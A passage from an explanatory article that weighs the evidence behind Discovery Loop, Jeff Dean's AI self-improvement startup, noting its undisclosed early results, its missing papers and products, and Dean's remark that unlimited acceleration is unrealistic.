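The company has started sharing "some early results" with a small group of companies, which Dean says have expressed excitement about what it is building. He doesn't say what the results are, who the companies are or whether any of them has paid. Alphabet is a natural guess for one of the companies, since it is an investor and plans to work with Discovery Loop on a research framework.

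These companies' excitement is weak evidence, particularly if some of them are also investors or suppliers. A report from one of them on the effect of putting a result into use would be much stronger evidence, like Google's report that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of its compute.

Neither Dean's post nor the news coverage of the seed round mentions a published paper, a released model, a benchmark result, a product or a named customer. Reuters' story on the round, carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites the company as the source for its descriptions of the loops and the early results. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (HedgeCo Insights, 2026) calls the commercial plans undefined and adds that TechCrunch also noted how little Dean had said about what the company plans to sell.

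Dean told the Stanford audience that the company's initial work includes hardware design as well as machine learning research and engineering. He said he is interested in medical research, but the company will leave it until later.

No outside researcher appears to have assessed the company's results in public. Li, an investor, came closest to questioning them when she asked Dean whether people were overhyping the idea that self-improvement could accelerate without limit. He replied that such acceleration wasn't realistic, because training runs and experiments take time even when every step is automatic. His answer about the method was sensible, but it didn't include any results.

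Four months is a short time to publish serious research in, and many good companies have had nothing to show by then. Discovery Loop also has a commercial reason to keep its work secret, because a better training method is easy to copy. Still, it seems to plan to publish something, since readers of its blog can sign up for emails about "announcements and results".
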